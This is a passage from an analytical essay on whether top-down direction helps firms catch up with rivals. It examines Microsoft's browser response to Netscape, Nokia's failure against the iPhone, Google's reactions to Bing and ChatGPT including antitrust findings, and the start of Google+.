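Central direction should shorten catch-up time most when the firm knows what it is trying to build, the work needs more people or compute than one team has, and time is short. A rival's launch often shows the firm what to build and leaves it little time to do so. The benefit should come from pooling resources and choosing quickly, so a firm that announces a common goal without reallocating budgets and compute should gain little.

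Autonomy should do better when nobody knows what the target is. A firm with free researchers should produce a wider range of ideas than a directed one, including more that never become products. If nobody there has the power to pool resources behind the best ideas, a rival may be the first to sell a product based on them.

The outcome is hardest to predict when a rival has shown what is possible but not how to do it. Bolton and Farrell's argument favours a quick central choice, while March's favours continuing to pursue several approaches. Setting the goal centrally and leaving researchers some freedom over methods is a plausible compromise, though none of these models determines how much freedom to leave.

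Some results would weaken the case for central direction. If separate teams voluntarily pooled their compute and caught up about as fast as a directed firm, central direction would look less necessary. If a firm removed most of its launch reviews, left its researchers' projects alone and then sped up, vetoes would be the more likely cause of its earlier delay. If a directed firm had a clear target and plenty of compute but still stayed behind, it would probably lack the necessary knowledge or the will to use it.

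The harm from giving up research may not appear for years, so evidence from soon after a reorganisation will tend to make central direction look better than it is.

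## Microsoft against Netscape and Nokia against the iPhone

Orders from the top should help most when a rival has already shown what to build and there is little time to build it. Microsoft was in that position in 1995, as Netscape's web browser spread, and Nokia was in it from 2007, when Apple launched the iPhone. Executives at both companies pushed hard for a competing product. Microsoft overtook Netscape within a few years, but Nokia never made a phone to match the iPhone and eventually sold its phone business to Microsoft.

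### What Microsoft's staff had already done

Some of Microsoft's staff took the internet seriously about a year before its chief executive, Bill Gates, did. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) traces the history, partly through e-mails and memos disclosed in the later antitrust case. In April 1994 the senior team heard a formal proposal that Microsoft make a browser and other internet software for the mass market. The team agreed only to add the "plumbing" that would let a Windows PC connect to the internet, and left browsers to other firms.

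The decision was reasonable given what the team knew. Windows had about 100 million users, while only 4 to 6 million people used any wide-area network, and many of those were scientists and engineers. Gates and his colleagues expected online services to reach the mass market when broadband did, early in the next century. They were already building their own service, the Microsoft Network (MSN), to prepare for that. In autumn 1994 Gates still doubted that anyone could make much money from applications built on the internet's open standards, which any firm could use.

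Brad Silverberg, a fairly senior manager, disagreed, and in the summer and autumn of 1994 he organised a secret group to study the internet. The group had few resources, but by the end of the year it had arranged to license Mosaic, an early browser from the University of Illinois. One of its members, Ben Slivka, later led the team that built the first three versions of Internet Explorer. In April 1995 the group set up an evening of web browsing for Gates, with instructions on where to go, and he spent much of the night browsing. By then Netscape was earning money from business customers and inviting other firms to write software for its browser, much as Microsoft did with Windows.

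This history complicates the idea that Microsoft responded well because it was centralised. Product teams ran their own development, but Gates and a few others made the strategic decisions, including some very small ones. After they decided against a browser, the company deliberately assigned almost nobody to study the web. Bresnahan and colleagues think this bottleneck at the top helped delay the response. Microsoft had a browser to build on in 1995 largely because a few people had disobeyed.

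### What the order changed

Gates sent senior staff his memo, "The Internet Tidal Wave", on 26 May 1995 (1995 Blog, *25 years on Bill Gates Internet Tidal Wave memo*, 2020). He wrote that a focus on the internet was "crucial to every part of our business" (quoted in Fortune, *By invoking the legendary 1995 tidal wave memo*, 2023). He also reversed the company's priorities and described several ways it could lose its position. Browsers might take on so many of an operating system's functions that Windows lost its value. Combined with Java, a new technology from Sun Microsystems, they might also make it easier for rivals to sell operating systems. A device much cheaper than a PC might be enough for people who only wanted the web. The next day, Silverberg's group issued the final draft of its own paper, Slivka's "The Web is the Next Platform".

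Even with the chief executive's support, Microsoft could do little immediately. Launching Windows 95 remained its first priority until August. The first version of Internet Explorer, released at the same time, was a hurried modification of Mosaic. Netscape had nearly a year's lead, and had rewritten its browser from scratch and tested it on many users. Microsoft did not give outside developers an internet strategy to follow until December.

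Microsoft then created the Internet Platform and Tools Division outside the Windows group. The division grew to 4,500 people and did not have to follow the company's usual process, in which large teams consulted widely and took several years over a release. Its programmers watched what Netscape did and added features in response. Gates and the other top managers kept the right to intervene and often did.

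By the third version, in August 1996, Internet Explorer was only modestly worse than Netscape's browser. The fourth version, in September 1997, had nearly caught up, about two and a half years after Gates changed his mind and about three years after Netscape released its first browser.

Central direction probably deserves much of the credit for this. Silverberg's group could study the web without permission, but it could not have hired thousands of people or exempted them from the company's procedures. But the same central managers had held the work back in the year before those two years of fast work.

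### Better software or better distribution

When Microsoft's browser matched Netscape's in quality, people who already used Netscape still had little reason to switch. Bresnahan and colleagues consider the technical effort necessary but not sufficient, and conclude that Microsoft's late start had left it with "no legal way to win the browser war".

Microsoft could also use Windows to win. Its contracts required PC makers to include Internet Explorer on new computers, and its Windows marketing staff threatened makers that also shipped Netscape. Microsoft didn't need Netscape's users to switch, because people were buying computers at a record pace, often to get online for the first time, and these newcomers could soon outnumber existing users.

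This can work quickly. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Netscape has 10 million users and 20 million new users arrive each year. Of the new users, 70 percent keep Internet Explorer, which came with their computer, and the rest choose Netscape. After a year Internet Explorer has 14 million users and Netscape has 16 million. After two years Internet Explorer leads by 28 million to 22 million, even though no Netscape users have switched.

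Internet service providers also gave browsers to their customers, including people with older computers. Microsoft paid most of the smaller providers to distribute only Internet Explorer. America Online (AOL), the largest provider, insisted on a place on the Windows desktop, where Microsoft favored its own service, MSN. Microsoft refused at first but later agreed, and AOL made Internet Explorer its default browser.

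The US government's antitrust case examined these practices. A filing by the US Department of Justice quotes an April 1996 memo in which Brad Chase of Microsoft called the browser a "no revenue product" but told colleagues to worry about its share as much as Gates did. In *Testimony of Franklin M. Fisher*, the government's economist accused Microsoft of trying to divide the market with Netscape in June 1995. According to FindLaw, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found in 1999 that Microsoft had used its monopoly in PC operating systems to reduce Netscape's share. Microsoft pointed to his separate finding that Internet Explorer's rapid improvement had given Netscape an incentive to improve its own browser.

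Development and distribution both mattered, but their effects on market share are hard to separate because they overlapped. Microsoft was already supplying Internet Explorer with new PCs when it was much worse than Netscape's browser, and Netscape still dominated. Without Windows, a good browser would probably have come too late. The shrinking gap in quality is better evidence of how well Microsoft directed its engineers than the change in market share, since a firm without a dominant operating system could have organised its programmers just as well and still lost.

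The distribution campaign does offer some evidence about central direction, because it required one part of Microsoft to accept losses for the benefit of another. The Windows marketing staff had to quarrel with PC makers, their main customers. MSN's staff, some of whom had worked on it since 1992 with top management's support, lost their favoured place on the desktop, and many resigned over the following year. The three groups probably would not have agreed to this on their own.

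### Diseconomies of scope

A firm has economies of scope when it can run two businesses more cheaply or better together than apart. Unilever, for example, sells ice cream and deodorant through the same distribution channel. Bresnahan and colleagues argue that Microsoft faced diseconomies of scope, in which sharing something between two businesses hurts one or both of them.

A firm can often avoid the problem by giving a new business its own factory or sales force, but it cannot do this with every asset. All of a company's divisions share its credit rating, for example, and customers who lose confidence in one division may lose it in the others. Bresnahan and colleagues call such assets "necessarily shared". Separate offices, budgets and managers do not remove the conflict over these assets, and senior managers cannot design incentives that make each division care only about the whole firm.

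At Microsoft, the conflict was over the company's reputation with outside developers and its control of distribution. The browser division wanted Internet Explorer to run on Macintoshes and older versions of Windows, because Netscape's browser did. The Windows group wanted it to run only on Windows 95, to give people a reason to upgrade. Netscape had also designed its browser to let developers write programs that would run inside it on any kind of computer. The browser division needed to offer the same, but this would help developers do without Windows. Microsoft's treatment of PC makers also gave outsiders good reason to doubt that its browser would stay open for long.

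IBM had a similar experience with the personal computer. In 1980 its chief executive, Frank Cary, backed a group in Boca Raton, Florida, that planned to build a PC in less than a year from outside parts and sell it through outside shops. Any senior manager who objected had to travel to headquarters immediately to defend the objection, and for a year none did. By 1984 the PC division had revenues of more than $4 billion, which would have made it the world's third-largest computer company had it been independent. But when a cheap home model, the PCjr, sold badly, other divisions complained that such failures hurt the reputation for reliability they needed to sell mainframes. IBM's sales force also resented losing sales to retailers such as Sears. IBM ended the division's independence in early 1985. Its new PCs then went through the company's normal consultations, reached the market later than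 competitors' machines, and were expensive. IBM lost its leadership of the PC industry. The replacement effect does not explain the quarrel, which began before PCs were taking sales from mainframes.

Microsoft's top managers mostly sided with the browser division while Netscape was a threat. Soon after Internet Explorer 3, they abolished the separate division and gave the Windows group control of the browser. Many of the managers who had most wanted to build an internet business left. Bresnahan and colleagues think the choice hurt Microsoft badly in the long run, because it had little part in the growth of online shopping, social networking or search, where its Bing later competed with Google.

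They do not call the choice a mistake. It protected Windows and Office, which they describe as the two largest profit streams ever created, and nobody can know whether an independent browser business would have earned more than it cost. The antitrust case may also have made Microsoft more cautious about the internet, and it is hard to separate that effect from the effect of the reorganisation. Two histories are also too few to show how often diseconomies of scope are this severe.

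Both companies had roughly followed Christensen's advice to put a new technology in a semi-autonomous unit, and both units did well at first. Each stayed independent only as long as the chief executive was willing to defend it against the older, more profitable business. Central decisions can quickly start a new business or end its independence.

### Nokia saw the iPhone coming

Nokia dominated the smartphone market when Apple entered it. Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, give these shares of worldwide smartphone sales:

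| Maker | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nokia | 49% | 41% | 39% | 34% |
| RIM (BlackBerry) | 10% | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Apple | 3% | 7% | 14% | 16% |
| Samsung | too small to report | 4% | 4% | 8% |

Nokia still sold about twice as many smartphones as Apple in 2010, which helps to explain why many of its staff did not feel they were losing. It was doing much worse in expensive phones. Its first touch-screen phone, the 5800, sold well in 2008 but came out about a year and a half late. In 2009 Nokia released a rival to the iPhone, the N97, whose quality one top manager called a "total fiasco". The N8 followed in October 2010, more than three years after the iPhone, and reviewers still found it clumsy to use. By then Nokia had replaced its chief executive, and in February 2011 it turned to Microsoft for software.

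Nokia had fairly good specifications of the iPhone about a year before its launch, so ignorance does not explain the delay. According to a manager who worked closely with him, the chief executive raised touch screens in every executive meeting, spoke directly to technical managers about them, and wrote them into people's targets. Little came of the order, even though it was clear and came early.

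### Fear and false progress

Vuori and Huy conducted 76 interviews between November 2012 and February 2014 with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. They interviewed some people, including the former chief executive, several times. To limit hindsight bias, they asked people at different levels to describe the same events separately, and pressed them to recall particular meetings instead of general impressions. They also reviewed nearly 1,000 articles and books, and some interviewees shared internal reports, e-mails and notes.

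They found that Nokia's top managers were afraid of competitors and investors. One said his hair stood on end when he learned that the iPhone would run on iOS, which Apple had developed from its computer software. Nokia's smartphones mostly used Symbian, an older operating system that developers found difficult to work with. Nokia was developing a replacement, MeeGo, but it would take years. Top managers feared that Symbian's sales would fall if they publicly admitted how weak it was, so they demanded faster work without fully explaining why it was urgent.

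Middle managers were much less worried about Apple. Some dismissed the iPhone as a bad phone because the first model lacked 3G, the faster mobile network of the time. They feared their superiors and each other. Many had seen or heard of the chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, shouting at people, and one executive reportedly hit a table so hard that pieces of fruit flew off it. Managers who said a deadline was impossible could lose responsibilities to someone who promised to meet it. Those who wanted to stay in Finland had few comparable employers to move to.

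Nokia managers agreed to deadlines they did not believe in, and then hid the delays. One recalled a supervisor telling staff to move the points on a chart to make progress look better. One unit kept quiet about a delay because it expected another to miss its deadline first, which would give everyone more time. Top managers had little expertise in software and could not tell from a demonstration how much work remained.

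The false reports led Nokia's executives to keep passing up software repairs that may well have been worth making. One top manager remembered that products came out a year or two late but were always said to be only a month or two away. Executives who think a phone is two months from completion won't stop for six months to repair its underlying software, even if the phone is actually eighteen months away.

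They also kept asking for more phones. Nokia ran 40 to 50 product programmes a year across five units, and each unit wanted its own changes to Symbian. The programmers added one patch after another and never had time to modernise the system. Nokia's executives set a common goal and applied a great deal of pressure, but they continued to divide the resources needed to reach it. Because they did not concentrate people on one phone or one operating system, as Microsoft had on one browser, Nokia is a weak test of central direction.

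### Other explanations for Nokia

Huy and Vuori acknowledge in *The Lessons of Nokia* that others blame software or complacency for Nokia's decline. The software explanation is serious, because Apple had spent decades on operating systems, while Nokia's strengths were radio technology and hardware. Even perfectly honest reports would not have modernized Symbian or given Nokia Apple's experience with operating systems.

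Other phone makers had trouble too. Motorola's share of all mobile phones fell from 14 percent in 2007 to 2 percent in 2010, and Sony Ericsson's fell from 9 percent to 3 percent. They probably did not all have Nokia's problem with fear. A simpler explanation is that phone makers came to compete on software, which the older ones were not good at. Samsung was the main exception, and it adopted Google's Android operating system instead of relying on its own.

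Honest reports might still have led Nokia to give up on Symbian sooner. Its executives did not want the company to become a mere hardware maker, and one admitted that this made the optimistic reports easier to believe. If they had known in 2008 how far behind they were, they might have bought software from outside before losing so much of the market, though it is much less clear whether that would have saved the phone business.

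Fear also does not fully explain Nokia's failure, even on Vuori and Huy's own evidence. The chairman already had a temper in the years when Nokia was very successful. Steve Jobs was notorious for frightening managers at Apple, which still made the iPhone. Vuori and Huy suggest that Jobs understood the technology well enough that subordinates could not mislead him. Fear probably does the most damage when senior managers cannot independently check what people tell them.

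The interviews took place after everyone knew that Nokia had lost, so people may have remembered more doubts than they had at the time. A middle manager who missed a deadline also has an obvious reason to blame a frightening boss. Vuori and Huy showed their explanation to 23 of the people they had interviewed, and 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 former managers, but only 37 replied, of whom 34 agreed. This agreement does not establish the cause of Nokia's failure, because the people who agreed had all been through it together.

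A consultant's report from 2007 mentioned a lack of courage at Nokia, and two employees' notes from 2005 to 2007 described fear among their colleagues. These documents make it more likely that the fear was real at the time. They cannot show how much sooner Nokia would have had a good phone if people there had been less afraid, and the study doesn't compare Nokia with another company. Vuori and Huy say fear was only one of the causes.

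### Direction needs accurate reports

Nokia's executives had authority over the schedules, but they depended on middle managers to tell them which ones were possible. When the executives pressed harder, the managers' reports became less accurate, and the executives responded by pressing harder still. More control over budgets and staff would not have solved this, because the executives would have used it to carry out plans based on false information.

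Microsoft's top managers could judge progress more easily than Nokia's could. Microsoft told employees to bring them both ideas and disagreements, and anyone could compare each release of Internet Explorer with Netscape's latest browser, so a group that exaggerated its progress would have had trouble hiding it for long. At Nokia, much of the problem was in unfinished software that few executives could assess.

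Even with accurate information, Gates and his colleagues rejected a sensible proposal for a browser in April 1994. Their advantage over Nokia's executives was that employees who disagreed could keep working and later show Gates that circumstances had changed. A company that directs its staff closely may need to let some of this work continue, even when it looks like disobedience.

Nokia later tried to improve the information its top managers received. Vuori and Huy (2022) studied the company's move from phones to network equipment between 2007 and 2013 in *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making*. The research drew on 120 interviews, according to *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018). The board set new rules for how it and the top managers talked to each other, and asked for many strategies instead of a single plan. It also encouraged managers to look at data that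 contradicted their instincts. Nokia did change direction, but leaving a failing business may be easier than catching up in it.

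## Google search against Bing and AI chatbots

Google depends heavily on the advertisements it sells beside search results, so a better search engine would threaten it as directly as Netscape's browser threatened Windows. Microsoft launched Bing in 2009, and from late 2022 people began asking OpenAI's ChatGPT questions they would once have typed into Google. Bing never became a serious threat, but ChatGPT looked like one, and Google took about a year and a half to put AI-written answers on its main results page. The evidence about Google's motives between the launches of Bing and ChatGPT is unusually good, because the US government sued Google for monopolising search and its internal emails came out at the trial.

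### Thousands of small changes

Google improves search mostly through small changes, and it tests each one before release. In a live experiment, it gives the new version to a small, randomly chosen group of people. Google says it then checks whether they clicked on the new feature, scrolled past it, or waited longer for the page to load. According to Search Engine Land's *Peeking Into the World Of Google’s Algorithm Changes*, an independent analyst prepares the statistics for a meeting where engineers debate the change. Levy (2010), in *How Google's Algorithm Rules the Web*, described one of these weekly meetings, attended by about three dozen engineers, product managers and executives. Legal and privacy experts now review changes too. Google (2011) said it would not launch a change unless the data showed that it helped users, and the company gave much the same rule with its figures for 2023.

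| Year | Tests | Changes launched |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | more than 6,000 changes tested | about 500 |
| 2011 | about 20,000 experiments | 525 |
| 2019 | more than 17,000 live experiments | about 3,600 |
| 2023 | more than 700,000 experiments; 16,871 live experiments | 4,781 |

The rows count different things, so they are little help in judging whether approval has become easier. In 2011 Google ran about 38 experiments for every launch.

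This system mixes bottom-up proposals with strict review. By Sah and Stiglitz's reasoning, strict review suits a product with billions of users, and engineers can always resubmit a good change that was rejected. The weakness of the review is that it compares every change with the current page. A slightly better way of ranking links can pass easily, but a replacement for the links may fail for a long time because early versions will probably be worse for most queries.

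### Bing never took the lead

Microsoft launched Bing in June 2009, marketed it heavily and then bid to power Yahoo's search. That June, the New York Post reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin was so rattled that he had put a team of top engineers on urgent upgrades. The report relied on unnamed insiders, and Google's later changes do little to confirm it.

Two of those changes were large. Google added real-time results from Twitter and blogs, which Gizmodo's *Inside Google's Secret Search Algorithm* listed in early 2010 as the latest major update. In 2010 it also redesigned how it indexed websites, a change called Caffeine. Google's search chief, Amit Singhal, considered Caffeine its biggest change until 2013, according to *Google updates search formula* (Liedtke, 2013). Google might well have made both changes without Bing. People were posting news on Twitter regardless of Bing, and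 rebuilding an index of the web takes so long that the work had probably begun before June 2009.

Google also became more willing to talk about search. Boulton speculated in *Google May Be Baiting Microsoft Bing as It Opens Up on Search* that Google may have done this to provoke Microsoft.

Bing did not have a product lead. Its staff admitted to Levy that Google was still far better at returning relevant results, but they hoped to excel at a few kinds of query and so get people used to trying a different search engine. Singhal responded by showing Levy what Google could do with the query "mike siwek lawyer mi", which combines a name, a job and an abbreviation for Michigan.

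There is therefore no catch-up time to measure, and the case offers little evidence of whether Google could organise an urgent response. It is a better example of how Google behaves when a rival is rich and persistent but has a worse product.

### What the antitrust court found

The US Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly through contracts that paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make it the default search engine. *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), in which Mehta set the remedies, restates the main findings. Google's market share had grown from 80 percent in 2009 to 89.2 percent in 2020. Half of all US queries went through the defaults these contracts covered, and another 20 percent came from people who had downloaded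 Google's Chrome browser themselves.

Google paid its distribution partners more than $26 billion in 2021, and Apple alone an estimated $20 billion in 2022. The contracts kept rivals from collecting the queries they needed to improve their results. They also gave Apple a reason not to build its own search engine, as Apple executive Eddy Cue largely conceded in court.

In his 2024 ruling, Mehta also considered how much pressure Google was under to keep its search results good. Google had concluded from a 2020 study that making them significantly worse would pose little threat to its search revenue. He treated this as evidence of monopoly power, since a firm with strong competitors has to worry that unhappy customers will leave.

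Suppose search earns 100 a year and maintaining its quality costs 3 (both figures are invented). If 10 percent of users would otherwise leave for a rival, the work saves 10 and the firm should do it. If only 1 percent would leave, the work saves 1 and the firm loses 2 by doing it. The engineers, the managers and the way they choose projects are the same in both cases. The firm in the second case may look slow or complacent, but reorganising it would not give it a reason to move faster.

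This is the weak incentive Shapiro describes. Unlike the replacement effect, it does not require the incumbent to have a new product in mind.

The study does not show that Google let its search results get worse. Google kept launching thousands of changes a year, and Mehta accepted that it was still the best search engine. Some of that effort may have come from professional pride, or from longer-term business considerations than one study could measure. The study's finding also depended on users having few good alternatives in 2020, and a strong new rival could have changed it quickly.

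### The 2019 "code yellow"

Google did react quickly when its search revenue was in danger. On 1 February 2019, finance staff discussed raising the search team's targets by 3 to 4 million daily users to match what the sales side needed. Shashi Thakur, a manager in search, replied that there was no "knob to tune" that would produce an exact number of users. Gomes, Fox and Thakur then argued by email about whether search should have such targets at all (*Getting ridiculous*, 2019).

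Thakur compared search to a shopping mall. If shoppers find what they want quickly, they look at fewer products on each visit, although they may visit more often. Similarly, better search results can reduce the number of queries and therefore the number of ads people see. Thakur expected the improvement to help Google in the long term, but the finance and ads teams were worried about quarterly results.

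On 5 February two ads executives declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, for search revenue. Their email, *Search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019), gave three causes. Queries were growing much more slowly than forecast, especially on desktop computers. Changes meant to raise revenue were slightly late, and some advertisers were spending less than expected. The executives asked the search and Chrome teams to each name one person to investigate the slow query growth, and set up a core team that met three times a week. The emergency would end once revenue had met the forecast for at least a week and the planned launches were on track.

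Darin Fisher, who worked on Chrome, suspected that Microsoft's Edge browser and the spread of Windows 10 were a significant factor. If so, Microsoft was hurting Google a little through distribution, not through a better search engine.

Ben Gomes, the head of search, wrote the next morning that his team was "getting too close to the money". He would help investigate lost queries but not lost revenue, and he wanted more attention on innovation and on privacy, where the small search engine DuckDuckGo was a challenge. Google still reassigned engineers from search and Chrome to find out why queries had slowed, according to trial testimony reported in The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023).

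The emergency ended in mid-March. Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of ads, praised the engineers' work but told Gomes that queries were still weak. In a reply he never sent, Gomes complained that most of search's staff had gone to growth projects and that research was getting too little. He added that his team could easily get more queries by making search worse, for example by turning off spelling correction. He testified that they would never have done this. The two met and agreed to replace the query count with a measure based on groups of queries.

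Google's *2019 Commercial OKR* (2019), a set of slides from late April, warned that growth in commercial queries was also slowing. In May, Jerry Dischler, one of the executives who had declared the emergency, wrote in emails that the ads side was "neutral to mechanism" as long as the lost revenue came back. Google (2019) had to produce those emails for the trial. Gomes left his post about a year after the emergency, and Raghavan went on to run both search and ads.

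The episode is evidence that Google's managers could concentrate people on one goal. They put together a team from several parts of the company within days and moved engineers to it within weeks. But finding the cause of a revenue shortfall is a much smaller job than building a new product, and everyone involved could see from the daily numbers whether they had succeeded.

Government lawyers also chose these emails to support their case. The emails show that the search team had to split its staff between research and meeting growth targets almost four years before ChatGPT. They do not show that Google made search worse to raise revenue, and Google denies that its ads affect its ordinary search results.

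### AI answers come to the results page

Google announced LaMDA, a conversational language model, in 2021 but did not release it as a public chatbot. In November 2022, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, said that letting people mass-produce text with such a system without controls would not be responsible. OpenAI launched ChatGPT four weeks later. In *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, O'Brien (2023) noted that Microsoft could add such tools to the workplace software it sold, while the benefits were less clear for Google, which depended on search ads. An analyst in the same article said that wrong answers are bad for a search engine.

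Google might have waited to release a chatbot to protect its ads, or to protect people's trust in its answers. That trust is one of the assets that Bresnahan and colleagues call necessarily shared, because a Google chatbot that gave false answers could have damaged search even if a separate division ran it.

Google released its own chatbot, Bard, in early 2023. Its search staff also worked on adding generative AI to the results page, under the name Project Magi. In May 2023, Google opened a test version, the Search Generative Experience, to people who signed up. In May 2024, it launched the feature on the main results page in the US as AI Overviews, which for some queries puts a language model's summary of the search results at the top of the page.

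The launch went badly at first, and people widely shared answers that recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza. Google had tested its AI features much as it tested other changes to search. Search Engine Land's *Inside Google’s secret search systems* describes a list of about 1,200 experiments in which one Magi item had reached its fifteenth revision. Such tests can miss strange answers to rare questions because they mostly measure how well a feature works on average.

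In 2025 Google added AI Mode, a part of search for exploring a subject at greater length. It is closer to a chatbot than AI Overviews are, so the catch-up time depends heavily on which product is counted. Google had a test version about five months after ChatGPT's launch and AI Overviews after about 17 months, but AI Mode did not reach US users generally until about 30 months after the launch.

By spring 2025, 1.5 billion people were using AI Overviews. Google could still make the answers more reliable. *How Google is starting to win the AI race*, a New York Times article that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer in May 2026, cites the Times' finding that the answers were right 90 percent of the time. Google disputed the analysis and said its answers were more accurate.

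### Did Google hold back to protect its ads?

After ChatGPT's release, Google put AI answers at the top of the most visited page on the web and gave users no way to turn them off. If it had mainly wanted to protect search advertising, it could have confined AI to a separate app. The simplest form of the prediction is therefore wrong, at least for this period.

There is more support for the narrower claim that Google would be most careful with queries from people who want to buy something. Testimony in the US District Court for the District of Columbia showed that Google tracked how many queries its Gemini app, the successor to Bard, was taking from search. It also wanted Gemini, which carried no ads at the time, to send commercial queries back to search, where Google could show ads beside the results. Google also refused OpenAI's request for search results that ChatGPT could use to check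 its answers, though it agreed to supply Meta.

AI Overviews may have reduced clicks on ordinary web results. This would seriously affect the websites, but Google earns nothing directly from those clicks, so such a loss of clicks does not show that Google gave up revenue for a better product.

Google does not seem to have lost much so far. Elizabeth Reid, a Google search executive, testified that US queries had risen by 1.5 to 2 percent since AI Overviews began and that people who used them were more satisfied. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Google's advertising revenue rose 16 percent to $77 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That total includes ads outside search, so it could conceal a weaker search business, though probably not a large fall.

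The query figures also need care because, as Thakur pointed out in 2019, a better answer can mean fewer queries and a worse one can make people search again. A rise in queries after AI Overviews began does not prove that AI Overviews caused it. Cue testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and Mehta thought chatbots were the likely reason. Both the rise and the Safari decline could be real, since Safari is only one of the ways people reach Google.

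Google has probably not yet had to choose between protecting search and disrupting it. As of 2025, chatbots had taken few commercial queries from search engines, so Google could add AI to search without losing many ads. This resembles Gilbert's exception to the replacement effect, in which an incumbent does well by selling the new product alongside the old one. The choice will be harder if people start shopping through chatbots. In *Nothing Is On Fire At Google*, Dias (2026) argued in October that Google's incentives may still lead it to protect search when it should disrupt it.

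The years before ChatGPT fit the prediction better. Google had a conversational model but did not release a chatbot while its search revenue was safe. Once a rival had a popular one, Google had a test version in search within months, even though its system of experiments and reviews was still in place. The economic theory predicts roughly this, because waiting no longer protected the old profits. But this is not a clean test, because language models were also improving quickly in those years, and the answers about rocks and glue suggest that Google's worries about accuracy were more than an excuse.

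### AI in the 2025 remedies ruling

No witness at the 2023 liability trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing made it central to the case. Judge Mehta wrote that AI had "changed the course of this case" and that the remedies had to keep Google from extending its dominance in search to chatbots.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that chatbots were not close to replacing search engines. People used both to get answers to questions, but they also used chatbots to write text or code, and still used search engines to find particular websites. Google estimated in March 2025 that its chatbot, Gemini, handled about 140 million queries a day, against 1.2 billion for ChatGPT. Judge Amit Mehta described the competition as intense and noted that AI companies had access to a lot of capital. Apple's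 Eddy Cue doubted that any existing search company could challenge Google for the default place on Safari, but thought that firms such as OpenAI and Perplexity might.

Judge Mehta barred Google from making exclusive distribution contracts for search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies, and sell them search results. OpenAI could therefore get a service similar to the one Google had refused to provide. Mehta did not order Google to sell Chrome.

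Google is also allowed to keep paying to be the default search engine. Mehta accepted that the payments discourage partners from switching, but feared that a ban would hurt phone makers and small browser developers, and might help Google by saving it billions of dollars. He was also more willing to allow the payments because AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. He is prepared to reconsider a ban if competition does not recover.

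## Google+ against Facebook

In 2011 Google put far more people to work on a single goal, a social network to match Facebook, than it did in the 2019 search emergency, and it kept many of them there for years. It launched Google+ a little over a year after deciding to build it. The product was good enough to alarm Facebook, but few people used it. The replacement effect probably had little to do with Google's late start, because a social network would have taken few sales from search advertising.

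### Orkut and Buzz

Google's first social network came out of its bottom-up culture. Orkut Büyükkökten, an engineer, built it as a "20 percent" project, one that employees chose themselves and worked on for a fifth of their time. Google launched it as Orkut in January 2004, within weeks of Facebook's launch. The site later became one of the most visited in Brazil and India but faded elsewhere. The United States accounted for about half its traffic in March 2004 and about 3 percent by 2014. Golgher (2014), a Google engineering director, announced that year that Orkut would close because YouTube, Blogger and Google+ had outgrown it.

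Orkut did well for one person's side project. It may also have been Google's best chance against Facebook, because in 2004 most people had not yet joined a social network and could join Orkut without leaving friends behind on another. A manager who moved a hundred engineers to Orkut that year might have changed the outcome, but would have had to guess how important social networks would become.

Wave, which combined e-mail and shared documents, followed in 2009. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive until April 2011, and his colleague Jonathan Rosenberg recall in *How Google Works* (extract published by Outlook Business) that it thrilled a few expert users and confused everyone else. Google had stopped work on it by summer 2010.

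Google launched Buzz inside Gmail in February 2010 and automatically connected people with those they e-mailed, so that the network would not start empty. The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that Google did not adequately tell users that it would make their most frequent contacts public by default. These contacts included former spouses, patients and competitors. The FTC also alleged that some people who clicked "Nah, go to my inbox" were still enrolled in parts of Buzz. Google changed the service after thousands of complaints, and in March 2011 it agreed to 20 years of independent privacy audits.

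Google had tested Buzz only on its own employees, who loved it. Those employees probably had less to fear from a public list of their contacts than a doctor who e-mailed patients would. Buzz gave its users a ready-made network, but often not one made up of the people they wanted to share with.

### Who decided to take on Facebook

By 2010 Google had reason to worry about Facebook, where people were asking friends for recommendations they had once looked for on Google. Google's search engine had no access to most of what they wrote. Claire Cain Miller's New York Times report on the Google+ launch, reproduced in Justia's *Hangingout, Inc. v. Google, Inc*, cites May 2011 figures from the web traffic firm comScore. Google's sites had 180 million visitors and Facebook had 157 million, but visitors spent an average of 375 minutes on Facebook, compared with 231 on Google's sites.

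Accounts differ on who started the response. Schmidt and Rosenberg write that Vic Gundotra, who ran Google's mobile products, began it unasked in 2010 by inviting Bradley Horowitz, the head of social products, to lunch. International Business Times' *Google+*, drawing on interviews in Fast Company, reports that Urs Hölzle, a senior executive, wrote a memo demanding a decisive response and a large number of staff immediately, and that Google's leaders then chose Gundotra to run the project.

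Both accounts may be partly true, since Gundotra reported to Hölzle. But Schmidt and Rosenberg say that Google's earlier social failures had nothing to do with Gundotra, while Miller reports that Gundotra and Horowitz both worked on Buzz. Schmidt and Rosenberg's story of a volunteer who saw a problem is probably a little oversimplified.

However the project began, it was soon clearly directed from the top. Gundotra code-named it Emerald Sea. Fortune China's *王者之争*, a bilingual version of a 2011 Fortune feature, describes how Google set aside its freewheeling approach to innovation for a "more top-down style". Larry Page, the co-founder who succeeded Schmidt as chief executive in April 2011, attended the team's product reviews every Friday in the early months. He later moved his office and much of the executive suite into the team's building. One weekend he tried a prototype on his phone and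 found that posting a photo took too many steps. Gundotra defended the design, but Page insisted on a single click, and the team rebuilt the feature.

Google+ involved hundreds of engineers and almost all of Google's products, according to a Steven Levy report in Wired cited by a Fox News article in the Justia filing. Fortune's feature ranked it among the largest engineering projects in Google's 13-year history. Three years after the launch, Constellation Research's *Some Thoughts On The Downfall Of Google+* (2014) cited a TechCrunch report that Google was moving 1,000 to 1,200 employees off Google+.

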